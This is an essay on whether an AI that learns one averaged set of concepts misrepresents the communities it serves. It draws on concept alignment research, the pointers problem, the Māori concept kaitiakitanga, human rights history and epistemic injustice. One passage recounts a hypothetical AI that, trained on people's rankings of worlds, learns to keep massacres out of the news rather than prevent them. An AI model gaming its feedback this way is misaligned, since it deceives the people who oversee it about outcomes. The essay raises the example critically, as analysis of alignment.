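# Does an averaged set of concepts misrepresent the communities an AI serves?

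## How values depend on concepts, and what it means to average them

A concept system, or ontology, is the set of categories, and relations between them, that a person, community or AI uses to describe the world. A cook classes tomatoes as vegetables and a botanist classes them as fruits, and neither is wrong. Communities also differ in how they classify more important things, such as what counts as family, property or debt. A community here is any group whose members share practices and a way of using certain concepts, whether or not they share a country or language. An AI that learns from the text of many communities sees some of their categories far more often than others, and it may end up describing everyone with a single set. If its developers then state its goals in those categories, the AI could misdescribe people who use different ones, or help them towards something they never wanted.

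The worry rests on the claim that what people can want depends on the concepts they have. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of a young child who watches equal amounts of juice being poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and still believes the tall glass holds more. Because the child lacks an adult's concept of volume, the two may fail to agree on a fair share even though both want fairness. Their other example is an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both use the word "motion". The Aristotelian means changes of quality and the Newtonian means the mechanics of projectiles, and neither can assess the other's claims by their own standards. Machines can lack concepts too. Rane and colleagues attribute the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber to the car's lack of any concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

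A few months earlier, much of the same group had worked the idea out formally in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what reward a person is after from their actions. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food franchise. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that Alice wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the franchise. An observer who assumes that she sees the city as it is will conclude that she prefers fast food.

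The researchers modelled this with mazes that had hidden passages and compared two programs. The standard program computes P(R | ζ), the probability of a reward R given a path ζ, assuming that the walker plans with the true map. Theirs computes P(R, T̃ | ζ), the joint probability of the reward and the map T̃ that the walker has in mind. When simulated walkers did not recognise the passages, the standard program wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that they preferred the goal they kept reaching. The joint program recovered their true preference, even though they had reached their favourite goal in only one of three mazes. A hundred human participants judged the same paths, and their judgments were much closer to the joint program's than to the standard program's.

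They also give an upper bound on the harm from ignoring concepts. The gap in performance between the two approaches is at most γ/(1−γ)², times the largest possible reward, times the mismatch between the two maps, where γ (between 0 and 1) measures how much later rewards count. The first factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99. So for an agent that plans far ahead, a small conceptual mismatch can greatly reduce performance, although the actual loss may be smaller than the bound.

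Alice, however, is wrong about the building. Every case in the paper has an observer with the true map and a person with a poorer one, and the same goes for the adult and the child. Communities often differ without either having the better map. An AI that treated a community's concepts as a simplified version of its own would misunderstand the problem.

### Latent variables and the pointers problem

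A latent variable is a quantity that people infer rather than observe directly. For example, they infer temperature from the height of the liquid in a thermometer, and trust from seeing a neighbour hand over a spare key.

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) uses depression to show why this matters for values. Suppose five symptoms tend to occur together. We can describe this with ten links, one between each pair of symptoms, or with five links, one from a single hidden condition to each symptom. The second description is easier to think with, which is a good practical reason to adopt it. But Demski notes that many psychologists believe there is no hidden condition, only symptoms that reinforce one another. People who want to end depression may therefore want to change a variable that is missing from an equally well-informed observer's model of the world.

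Demski was commenting on John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which had stated the general difficulty. The essay starts from the fact that people care about things they cannot check. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. They want the missing person to be happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy that wish. So their values depend on the true state of latent variables in their own picture of the world, whatever they estimate that state to be.

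Now suppose an AI is meant to help. Its model has its own variables, and it must find out which of them, if any, corresponds to the missing person's happiness. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, and it includes the harder question of what "corresponds" means. In symbols, the person acts to maximise the expected value of u(X), where X stands for variables in the person's model. The AI's model has different variables, Y, so the AI needs a function f such that f(Y) can stand in for X. Such a function may not exist.

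Asking people to rank outcomes does not solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. The person gives low rankings to worlds where mass graves appear on the news but overlooks mass graves that go unreported, so the AI learns to keep massacres out of the news. The AI also can't simply use the human's model of the world, because it would inherit the human's errors. But if it keeps its own model, that model may not define what the human values.

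Wentworth argues that even an alien would probably arrive at something like the concept "tree", because examining one tree helps to predict what the next will be like. At the other extreme, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, which may not exist. Demski imagines a community whose members justify honesty, diligence and the ban on murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop both, or sort through the rules one at a time. Demski argues that they would want to think this through, and would not want an AI to take their first reaction as their real values.

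Demski also doubts that a good translation between two models always exists, and instead proposes the standard that people should have grounds to believe the AI's estimate tracks what they care about. For example, a patient may trust an excellent psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed they are.

Both essays consider one human model and one AI model. Pointing an objective means making an AI pursue what a particular concept in a world model refers to. With many communities, somebody has to decide whose concept that will be before any matching begins.

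### Different rankings and different things to rank

Two communities that disagree about a river may differ in their preferences or in their concepts. If they agree on how many megawatts of power and how many trout the river provides, but not on how many trout they would give up for a megawatt, they differ in preferences. They differ in concepts when one community wants to protect the river as a kind of thing that the other's description doesn't recognize, so they have no common list of things to rank.

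One can test for a difference in concepts by looking for two outcomes that one community counts as the same and the other as different. If the communities differ only in their preferences, they have value functions u₁(x) and u₂(x) over the same list of outcomes x. If they differ in their concepts, they have u₁(x) and u₂(y), and no rule turns x into y without blurring a distinction that somebody cares about. Voting and bargaining can in principle settle differences in preference, but they need a shared list of outcomes first, and the trouble with averaged concepts arises in drawing up that list.

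### Kaitiakitanga

Kaitiakitanga is a concept of the Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, that English speakers usually translate as "guardianship" or "stewardship". Te Ahukaramū Charles Royal's *Kaitiakitanga* (2012), an entry in Te Ara, the Encyclopedia of New Zealand, also begins with "guardianship, protection, preservation or sheltering". In the Resource Management Act 1991, which Te Ara quotes, Parliament defined kaitiakitanga as "the exercise of guardianship" by the people with authority over an area, in accordance with Māori custom and in relation to natural and physical resources, and added "the ethic of stewardship".

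McAllister, Hikuroa and Macinnis-Ng (2023), in *Connecting Science to Indigenous Knowledge*, call that definition incorrect. Following the scholars Marsden and Henare, they point out that a steward originally guarded someone else's property, and that Māori had no such idea of owning property before European contact. Their larger objection is that the word makes sense only together with several others.

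The most basic of these is whakapapa, the genealogy that connects everything in the world by descent from Ranginui, the sky father, and Papatūānuku, the earth mother. People are relatives of the forest and the river, which they may use but do not own, and descent determines which group owes care to which place. Without whakapapa, a kaitiaki, someone who exercises kaitiakitanga, becomes a guardian whom anyone could appoint. McAllister and colleagues have often heard scientists say "we're all kaitiaki now", and ask them to stop saying it.

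Mauri is a life force that binds the physical and the spiritual. Wastewater can weaken a lake's mauri, and one stated purpose of kaitiakitanga is to restore it. Mana is power, authority or prestige. According to Royal, a forest's mana can be seen in its blossom, its fruit and the birds that come to feed. A group's mana also depends on its land, and grows when the group can feed visitors from that land. Tapu, a state of sacredness and restriction, gives rise to the rāhui, a temporary ban on entering a place or taking food from it.

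McAllister and colleagues list recent rāhui, and the gloss fits some of them better than others. One tribal group closed the waters around Waiheke Island for two years because marine life was declining, and another closed part of Lake Taupō for eight weeks after a sewage spill. A guardian of natural resources might have done both. But Māori authorities also closed Okurei Point for six weeks after a landslide left human bones on the beach, and Ōkahu Bay for some days after a flood in the burial ground beside it. Those closures follow from tapu and are hard to explain as "stewardship" of a fishery.

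The two-outcomes test can be applied to the petrels of Moutohorā, or Whale Island. In 1963 the local Ngāti Awa authorities put a rāhui, or customary ban, on taking the birds because their numbers were falling. Population models later suggested that a small harvest would be sustainable, and in 2012 Ngāti Awa took chicks again. Two possible futures have equally many petrels. In one, the tribe harvests chicks and passes on the skill. In the other, rangers protect the island and nobody harvests. The two are equally good as guardianship of a bird population, but by the standards of kaitiakitanga the second has lost something important, and an AI with "guardianship" as its goal would have no reason to account for that loss.

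The Māori concept itself varies. McAllister and colleagues report that some Māori believe a kaitiaki can never be human, while others believe only humans can be. The concept's scope is also unsettled. Te Ara applies it to heirlooms and books of genealogy, and Milne and Kaa, in *When Artificial Intelligence meets Ancestral Intelligence*, ask whether Māori are still kaitiaki of their own knowledge now that technology companies hold and sell access to it. The statutory phrase about natural and physical resources barely covers that question. Roberts, Norman and colleagues (1995) warned in *Kaitiakitanga* that individual words taken into the prevailing culture often lose their real meaning.

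Actual disputes tend to mix concepts with interests. In February 2026 Tina Porou, a Māori environmental consultant, told Te Ao Māori News that the two bills meant to replace the 1991 Act would push Māori out of a "whakapapa based relationship" with the environment and into a "property rights system" (*Proposed Resource Management Act overhaul set to breach Treaty*, 2026). That complaint is about concepts. Porou also said that the bills change who has power, and people could make that complaint even if they agreed on every concept. One of the two bills became law on 29 September, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Natural Environment Bill* (2026).

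### Mean, majority and mixture

"Averaging" concepts can refer to three different operations, and much depends on which one an AI performs.

One way to average concepts is to take their mean, which produces a blended concept system. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers, which can be read as positions in a space. Suppose two numbers were enough to describe how a community thinks of caring for land, one for how far it is a matter of property and the other for how far it is a matter of kinship. One community sits at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), a concept that neither holds and that may not even be coherent, since it is unclear what it would mean for land to be half a relative. If the first community wrote 95 per cent of the text, the weighted mean is (0.95, 0.05), and little of the kinship view remains. Nobody can recover the original positions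 from the mean alone, because a single community of moderates would also sit at (0.5, 0.5).

Another option is to keep only the most common version, which gives a majority concept system, here (1, 0). Real people think this way, so the system is coherent, but it loses the minority's version. Translators do something similar when they choose the nearest meaning in the dominant culture, a habit that McAllister and colleagues blame for the translation "guardianship". The term "single concept system" covers both a blend and a majority version where the difference between them does not matter.

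The remaining operation is to learn a mixture of meanings and use context to select among them. English speakers do this with "bank", taking it to mean a lender or a riverside depending on context, rather than something halfway between. The probability of a meaning, given a word and a context, is the sum over communities of P(community | context) × P(meaning | word, community). A mixture need not lose anything, because the components stay separate. If the context is a tribe's own management plan, nearly all the weight can move to the tribe's sense of the word, and the answer is then the one that a model of that tribe alone would have given. The amount of text each community wrote affects only the starting weights. The joint program in the maze study is similar in that it keeps several possible maps and uses the walker's behaviour to select among them.

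A mixture can still misrepresent a community, though. The maze program can pick out only a map that is among its candidates, and a language model can switch only to a concept that it has learned. The written record may not help much with learning a minority's concepts. McAllister and colleagues cite a search of New Zealand's main ecology journal and its predecessor from 1953 to 2018, which found 111 articles containing "Maori" or "matauranga" (Māori knowledge), only three of which engaged meaningfully with that knowledge. A model that learned mostly from such articles could acquire the Māori words with English concepts attached. And when a prompt gives no hint of who is asking, the mixture relies on its starting weights and behaves like the majority. Experiments are needed to determine which operation best describes current language models.

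There are four competing positions on what to do. The first is that an AI should use a single shared concept system, because people's concepts overlap enough to support one and common goals need common terms. The second is that any such system wrongs minority communities by distorting their concepts or leaving them out. The third is that each community should have a separate value model, built in its own concepts. The fourth is that communities should keep their local concepts and translate between them through a lingua franca, a common set of concepts that groups use with one another.

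## The case for one shared set of concepts

People who defend a shared set of concepts usually argue that communities which share a river, a market or an AI need some common terms, and that small communities would be worse off without them. They can argue this without believing that everyone already thinks alike. Some of their arguments support a single concept system for every purpose, while others support only a lingua franca.

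### Claims and disputes between communities

Suppose an AI manages a river for a power company, a town and two tribal groups. If one of the groups thinks the AI has wronged it, the group has to describe the wrong in terms that the other parties, the developer and a court can all check. Translating separately between each pair of communities soon becomes impractical. Since n communities form n(n−1)/2 pairs, a hundred communities would need 4,950 sets of translations. With a common vocabulary, each community would need only one set, for a total of a hundred. A court also needs common terms to state a rule that binds everyone.

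Even a poor shared term has some use. New Zealand's 1991 Act defined kaitiakitanga as guardianship and required councils to have "particular regard" to it, which gave a tribe grounds to challenge a council that ignored it.

Weaker parties have often been the ones asking for common terms. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the Filipino general Carlos Romulo asked whether the Atlantic Charter, in which Churchill and Roosevelt had promised fundamental freedoms, was meant for only one side of the world. Lucas Tse recounts the episode in the University of Oxford's *Chinese have no concept of human rights*.

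The United Nations then set up a Commission on Human Rights, and people began sending it petitions. Eleanor Roosevelt (1948), in *The Promise of Human Rights*, recalled that the Commission, which she chaired, was not a court and could only tell petitioners that a future bill of rights might cover their case. The United States wanted to begin with a declaration that had moral weight but no legal force. Many smaller nations replied that oppressed peoples and minorities would feel cruelly deceived without a binding treaty. Roosevelt expected a treaty to reassure small nations that feared abuse by great ones.

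### Learning from larger communities

A small community may have written too little for a model to learn its concepts well from those texts alone. The model can learn them better by also drawing on what it learned from other texts, and partial pooling, a standard statistical method, shows how much to rely on them.

Suppose each community's version of a concept is a point on a scale, such as how strictly a fishing ban binds visitors. The communities' true positions vary around an overall average m with variance τ², and each text reveals its community's position with a random error of variance σ². If a community has n texts and their average reading is x̄, the pooled estimate of its position is

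w x̄ + (1 − w) m, where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

If σ² is 20 times τ², a community with 2,000 texts gets a weight w of 0.99 on its own evidence, and one with five texts gets only 0.2. The second community's estimate therefore comes mostly from other people's texts, but this usually makes it more accurate. Let d be the distance between the community's true position and the average. Pooling gives a smaller expected squared error than the community's own texts alone whenever d² < 2τ² + σ²/n. For the community with five texts, this holds unless it lies more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the average. If positions follow a bell curve, only about one such community in 70 would do better without pooling.

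Language models show a similar pattern. Alexis Conneau and colleagues found in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020) that a model did better on languages with little text when it also learned several more languages. But when a model of the same size had to learn too many, its performance fell.

The one community in 70 matters here because it is the one with unusual concepts and few texts. The calculation also requires putting every community on the same scale, which may be impossible when their concepts differ.

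A model can also combine knowledge from many communities without combining their concepts in its goals. It could use everything ornithologists know about petrels while pursuing a goal that Ngāti Awa had stated in their own terms. Transfer from larger communities is a good reason to train one model on everyone's text, but a much weaker reason to describe everyone in the same way.

### A list that the public can correct

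Anyone can read a single published list of terms, dispute it and propose changes. With hundreds of lists, few outsiders would know any one of them well enough to notice a mistake. A faction could also write its own interests into "the community's concepts" with little fear of being found out.

The drafting process of the Commission on Human Rights is a good example of public correction. According to Roosevelt, the Commission finished its drafts in Geneva on 17 December 1947, and governments received them in January, with comments due by early April. A drafting committee was to take up the comments in May, followed by the full Commission, the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly, and each body could object to a particular word.

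But this argument supports a list that people have written down. A language model may pick up a blended concept system in training, but nobody wrote that system, and nobody can delete a line from it. Someone who values public correction should therefore be unhappy to leave an AI's concepts to whatever average its training produces.

### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether communities could have wholly different concepts. If they couldn't, a shared set would look much less like an imposition.

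Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or as a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so two people have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. To regard someone's noises as speech, we have to credit the speaker with many precise beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could do that without translating the words. So evidence that we could never translate an activity at all also seems to be evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson accepts this conclusion but thinks it needs more support, so he considers how else anyone might recognise an alien scheme.

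Some propose that a conceptual scheme organises the world or our experience. Davidson answers that a language that organised the world would be a good deal like our own. He compares organising the world to organising a closet, which can only be done by arranging the things in it. The language must likewise pick out particular things, and we could see it doing so only by picking out those things ourselves.

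The other proposal is that a scheme fits the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable. Davidson uses a test that the logician Alfred Tarski devised for theories of truth. For every sentence s in a language, a theory of truth must yield a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p is a translation of s into the language of the theory. For example, "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson thinks this test, which relies on translation, captures our best understanding of truth. If he is right, we have no clear idea of what "true but untranslatable" means.

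Davidson then turns to partial failures. A friend sees a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". The friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or may use the word "yawl" differently. We can observe only which sentences people accept as true, and that depends both on what they mean and on what they believe. Davidson argues that we therefore can't begin to interpret anyone without assuming that they are right about most things, an assumption he calls charity.

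This gives defenders of shared concepts some support, since people who argue about kaitiakitanga must already agree about a great deal, including birds, islands, nets and grandparents. But Davidson rejects the stronger conclusion that all people share one scheme. He writes that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being one either.

He also accepts that a word in one language may have no match in another. We can understand such gaps as long as they are local, because the rest of the translation works. Kaitiakitanga seems to be such a gap, since McAllister and colleagues reject the usual translation but can still explain the concept in English.

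Davidson's principle of charity carries a risk when the interpreter is an AI. Under this principle, an interpreter prefers readings that make a speaker's sentences true by the interpreter's own beliefs. An AI with mostly majority beliefs would therefore tend to find majority meanings in what a minority says.

Davidson also argues that no evidence can force us to decide whether a difference lies in people's concepts or in their beliefs, which makes it hard to study conceptual differences separately. The two-outcomes test avoids some of this difficulty, because we can learn that a community regards two futures for an island as different without settling whether its concepts or its beliefs explain why.

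Shane Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, applies Davidson's argument to language models. The philosopher Beatrice Fazi had proposed that a language model, which has no senses, builds a self-contained world. Denson replies that the model's words are about the same world as ours, even if they refer to it imperfectly. On that view, people can correct a model's use of "lake" by pointing to lakes, though it would be harder to correct its use of "mauri" that way.

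### Human rights as a test case

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is probably the best-known attempt to write one set of terms for everyone. The General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948. No country voted against it, according to Humanium's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948*, though the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among those that abstained. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

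UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had tried to find out whether the world's traditions already agreed on human rights. The anthropologist Mark Goodale tells the story in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In the spring of 1947 UNESCO sent out 150 to 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies. One respondent, the British critic Herbert Read, thought that people could not even use the words "rights" and "freedoms" internationally without misunderstanding. A committee of experts drew conclusions from the replies and sent them to the Commission on Human Rights. Most of the Commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey, and the Commission voted 8 to 4 not to send the report to governments or use it in drafting.

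Decades later, some scholars cited the survey as proof that every culture already contained the principles of human rights. Goodale, in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, calls that claim implausible. In the archives, he found 22 replies that UNESCO had left out of its 1949 book on the survey, and letters from people who refused to take part, some of whom thought declarations of rights were obsolete. The Declaration is better evidence that people can negotiate common terms than that they already shared them.

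The negotiators looked beyond the West. *P.C. Chang and the Quest for a Global Ethic* (Roth, 2022) describes the role of Chang, a Chinese philosopher who was the Commission's vice-chair. He and the Canadian lawyer John Humphrey searched other traditions for counterparts to Western concepts such as rights, equality and dignity. Chang opposed any statement that God had created man in his image, because people of other faiths could not accept it. He also thought people would agree more easily on what was cruel than on what was just, so he preferred to start from the cruelties of the war.

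Chang wanted the text to include the Confucian concept of ren, which he explained as "two-man-mindedness", or sympathy for others. The drafters settled on the word "conscience". Tse, in the University of Oxford essay, notes that this was a different concept from ren. An individual can consult their conscience alone, whereas ren is about relations between people. The concept lost much of its meaning even though Chang was an influential drafter who could explain it to his colleagues in person, so the concepts of communities that send nobody to the drafting will probably lose more.

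Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part in UNESCO's project, gave the best-known explanation of how such different people could agree. According to the Catholic Herald, he recalled that supporters of opposed ideologies had drawn up a list of rights and said, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why". Maritain thought they could share convictions about what to do without sharing a theory behind them. A Christian and a rationalist, for example, might defend the same right with contradictory arguments.

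This works well until a new case comes up. Two people who oppose torture for different reasons will agree about the rack but may disagree about years of solitary confinement, because how far they extend the ban depends on their reasons. Human institutions deal with such disagreements through courts and further argument. An AI that had only the agreed words would have to draw its reasons from its training text, and those would mostly be the majority's.

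The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits objected to the whole project in his 1947 reply to UNESCO, part of which The UNESCO Courier reprinted. He asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. In his view, people were free only when they lived as their own society defined freedom. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) adds that he saw Euro-American ideas of the individual and of private property in the proposed rights, and feared they would serve imperialism. According to that account, Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, but the Association's journal published his text and people came to read it as the Association's position.

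His view leaves a dissenter with little to appeal to. If a society defines freedom in a way that excludes some of its members, those members can't use its definition to argue that they are unfree. In 1999 the members of the American Anthropological Association adopted a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. It takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline and commits the Association to protest when a society denies its own members the chance to realise their humanity.

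The anthropologists still held some of Herskovits's views. In 1999 they called for collective rights as well as individual ones, and in 2020 they wrote that earlier attempts to define human rights had been "culture-bound". But they had accepted the common vocabulary and were using it to argue for changes to its contents, roughly as a defender of shared terms would hope.

Sally Engle Merry, another American anthropologist, studied how people use these terms far from where diplomats wrote them. In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), Merry followed campaigns against gender violence from UN meetings to organisations in India, China, Fiji and elsewhere. Activists who knew both the UN and the local setting presented rights through local stories and images, a process that Merry calls vernacularisation. This changed the presentation much more than the core idea that each woman has a right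 to safety. Activists had to make their campaigns familiar enough to persuade people, but not so close to local ideas that they no longer challenged them.

Merry also found a case in which the common terms misled. Members of the UN committee on women's rights criticised bulubulu, a Fijian ceremony of apology and reconciliation, because families used it to keep rape cases out of court. But Fijians also used the ceremony to settle many other disputes, and local women's advocates objected to its use in rape cases, not to the custom as a whole. The vocabulary of rights helped outsiders identify a real wrong, but not understand what bulubulu was.

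### Coordination without shared concepts

Common terms may require less agreement than this history suggests. Psychologists and linguists often assume that people understand one another because growing up in the same community gives them similar concepts. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, call this the socialization hypothesis and argue that communication may not depend on having similar concepts.

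Kabbach and Herbelot tested the idea with computer models that learn the meanings of words from the words that appear near them. Each model represented a speaker and learned from a different body of text, which represented that speaker's past experience. Models of this kind compress what they learn into a limited number of dimensions, and researchers usually keep the dimensions along which the data vary most. Kabbach and Herbelot instead chose the dimensions that best reproduced a given set of similarity ratings for pairs of words. They did this to imitate how people in conversation concentrate on the aspects of meaning that matter at the time.

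The change almost always improved the match with the ratings, but a better match did not reliably bring the models' whole systems of meaning closer together. The researchers could also often make two systems fit together better by choosing uncorrelated dimensions. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that speakers need compatible concepts more than matching ones, and that communication is better described as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement.

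If that is right, a lingua franca can work without being anyone's whole concept system. Rangers and Ngāti Awa could agree on how many petrels there are, who may take chicks and in which months, and still have different ideas of what a kaitiaki is. If they also added "the tribe harvests chicks and teaches the skill" to their shared list of outcomes, an AI using the list could distinguish the two futures for Moutohorā without understanding everything that makes one of them better. But someone from Ngāti Awa would first have to know that the item was missing and be able to add it.

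However, these were models of text, not people. People in conversation can also notice and correct a misunderstanding. An AI that acts for years on a few agreed terms may give a community few chances to do this, and a lack of conflict might only mean that people have stopped complaining.

### Who pays for the common terms

The main objection to a lingua franca is that minorities do most of the work of learning it. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs examined this problem for English in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011). He supports the spread of English, partly because people need a common language to argue about justice across borders. But native speakers gain from it without having to learn another language, which he regards as free-riding. He suggests that groups should share the cost in proportion to what they gain.

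Usual practice falls far short of this standard. Suppose 95 people speak the common language and five do not. When the five learn it, each of them can talk to 95 new people and each of the 95 can talk to five, so each group gains 475 connections. If we measure the benefit by these connections, the two groups gain equally and should each bear half the burden of learning, but in practice the five bear all of it.

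The burden can be heavier with concepts. A Māori claimant who has to argue in terms of "guardianship" must learn how officials use the word and then explain whakapapa to show what "guardianship" leaves out. The officials can decide the claim without learning anything new, and they also decide what counts as using the word correctly.

Defenders of common terms reply that minorities would have even more work to do without them. A government or a large company can hire translators or ignore its neighbours, while a small community would have to learn each powerful neighbour's terms separately. Supporters of a lingua franca can still try to make it fairer, as Van Parijs does. He considers a tax on English-speaking countries, and argues that communities should be able to keep their own language in public life on their own territory. For an AI, the equivalent would be to make the developer pay for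 translation and to let communities use their own concepts in their own affairs. Language models could also do much of the translating cheaply, if they had learned the minority's concepts well enough.

This reply is convincing about the effort of learning, which money and software can reduce, but less so about the loss of meaning. Paying Chang would not have restored what was lost when ren became "conscience". To prevent that kind of loss, minorities would need the power to add their own terms to the common set and to say when others are misusing them. The majority would then have to do some of the learning.

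## The case that a single set of concepts wrongs minority communities

Critics of a single set of concepts tend to make three complaints together: that it describes a minority community inaccurately, that it leaves the community unable to make itself understood, and that the community had no say in it. Each complaint depends on different facts, so a community can have grounds for one without the others.

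Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI that defines a household as the people who live at one address. In one community, a household is everyone who eats at the grandmother's table, and one such household lives in three neighbouring flats. The AI records three small households, which is inaccurate by the community's standards, and offers them homes in different districts. When the grandmother protests, neither the form nor the AI has a way to record what she is saying, so the officials take her to mean that three families are fond of one another, and nobody in the community can change the definition.

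The office could solve one of these problems without solving the others. If an anthropologist wrote the office a perfect definition, the records would be accurate, but the community would still have had no say. Or the community might choose the definition itself but pick a poor one.

The complaint about accuracy requires the fewest assumptions. It requires only that the AI describes the community, or acts for it, using a concept that differs from the community's own, and that the difference matters to its members. A rich and powerful community could make this complaint too.

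The complaint about being understood is harder to establish. Community members must have something to convey to a person they depend on, they must be unable to convey it with the concepts they share with that person, and this gap in shared concepts must have an unfair cause. Anyone who blames an AI must also show that it widened the gap or kept it open, since the housing office's paper forms may have used the same definition for decades.

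The complaint about having no say does not depend on whether the concepts are accurate. It requires that someone applies categories to the community with real consequences, that members cannot contest those categories, and that they had a right to contest them. Whether they had that right is a moral question, which no study of an AI's outputs could settle. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) supports the claim that they did with the history of anthropology. Anthropologists developed many of their concepts in the service of colonial administrators and imposed them on people who had no part in writing them. Schmer-Galunder thinks AI developers are now roughly where anthropologists were in 1920, and wants communities to have more authority over what their own practices mean.

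### Hermeneutical injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker developed the best-known version of the complaint about not being understood. In *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) explains that a society has a pool of concepts that almost anyone can use and expect others to understand. Groups with more power contribute more to the pool. Groups that get less than a fair chance to contribute are more likely to have experiences that they can't explain to a teacher, an employer or a jury. Fricker calls the resulting wrong "hermeneutical injustice", where "hermeneutical" means "to do with interpretation".

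Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University. Falbo (2022) recounts in *Hermeneutical Injustice* that Wood quit because of her boss's persistent sexual advances and then applied for unemployment insurance. She had to give a reason on the form, but the term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so she wrote "personal reasons" and her claim failed. Later she and a group of other women talked through such experiences, settled on the term and campaigned to bring it into common use.

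Wood could not fully explain her experience even to herself. Members of a minority community with its own concepts, by contrast, usually understand one another well and have trouble making themselves understood only to outsiders. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, reports that critics thought Fricker had overlooked such groups. Fricker replies that her account always allowed for them, and gives the example of Caribbean immigrants to Britain after the war and their children. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers, who already considered themselves British citizens and so saw nothing for Britain to accept or reject. A Māori claimant facing officials who know only the concept of "guardianship" has much the same difficulty.

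A single concept system inside a widely used AI would work much like Fricker's shared pool, and the communities that write the most text would contribute the most to it. Fricker also holds that this injustice can occur without a culprit, and that a listener who fails to understand is usually not to blame. Developers could therefore contribute to the injustice without any prejudice, and better intentions alone would not end it.

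But a group may have good reasons to keep a concept to itself. Fricker cites the novelist Alice Walker, whose parents, raising their children in the segregated American South, taught them to see white people as "stunted" and to treat their behaviour like the weather. The family drew strength from this understanding, and sharing it with white neighbours could have been dangerous. So if an AI lacks a community's concept, that doesn't prove anyone has wronged the community.

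*Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, distinguishes three kinds of exclusion: from forming concepts, from getting access to them, and from applying them. An AI could contribute to all three. A group like Wood's might try to work out a new idea with an assistant that keeps suggesting "flirting". A pupil might never come across a grandparent's concept because the AI tutor never uses it. A claimant might know exactly what to say, but the AI handling the claim might file it under a different concept.

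### Generative hermeneutical ignorance

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's idea to systems that produce text and images. It uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for when such a system misrepresents marginalised groups, or leaves them out, because it lacks the cultural understanding to portray them. Its example is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney, which a blogger discussed in 2023, of a time traveller taking selfies with people of the past. Native Americans and Japanese warriors grin at the camera like Americans on holiday, and in one picture Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztec warriors.

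Kay and colleagues argue that people can repair their misunderstandings through dialogue and education, whereas a model's mistakes come from its lack of a body and a cultural history. That contrast looks weaker now than in 2024, because a user can explain a concept to a current language model and have it use the concept for the rest of the conversation. The correction usually doesn't carry over to other users' conversations, though, so members of a small community may have to give the same explanation repeatedly.

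The pictures of grinning warriors are good evidence of inaccuracy but weaker evidence of hermeneutical injustice, because nobody in the example is trying to explain something and failing. A stronger example would be something like a school that illustrates local history with these pictures, and a child who can't get the teacher to see what is wrong with them.

Kay and colleagues also describe unequal access to information. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, the model gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. This is a serious fault, but Turkish and Kurmanji speakers have the same concept of a death, so the difference is in the facts reported.

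### Mollema's argument about erasure

Thomas Mollema makes a more ambitious claim, which is that language models may gradually put minority concepts out of use. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, calls this "generative hermeneutical erasure". His argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Western text, most of it in English, dominates the data that language models learn from. (Empirical.)
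2. The models therefore explain things in Western concepts by default, even when they can define other concepts and even when they answer in other languages. (Empirical.)
3. Many users take these answers as objective, and not as the view of one culture. (Empirical.)
4. As people rely more on AI to learn and to look things up, they use their own community's concepts less, and some of those concepts disappear. (Empirical, and mostly a prediction.)
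5. When this happens to communities whose knowledge colonial powers had already devalued, it wrongs their members, who lose ways of making sense of their lives together. (Moral, with a historical premise inside it.)

If all five are true, language models wrong these communities whether or not anyone intends it.

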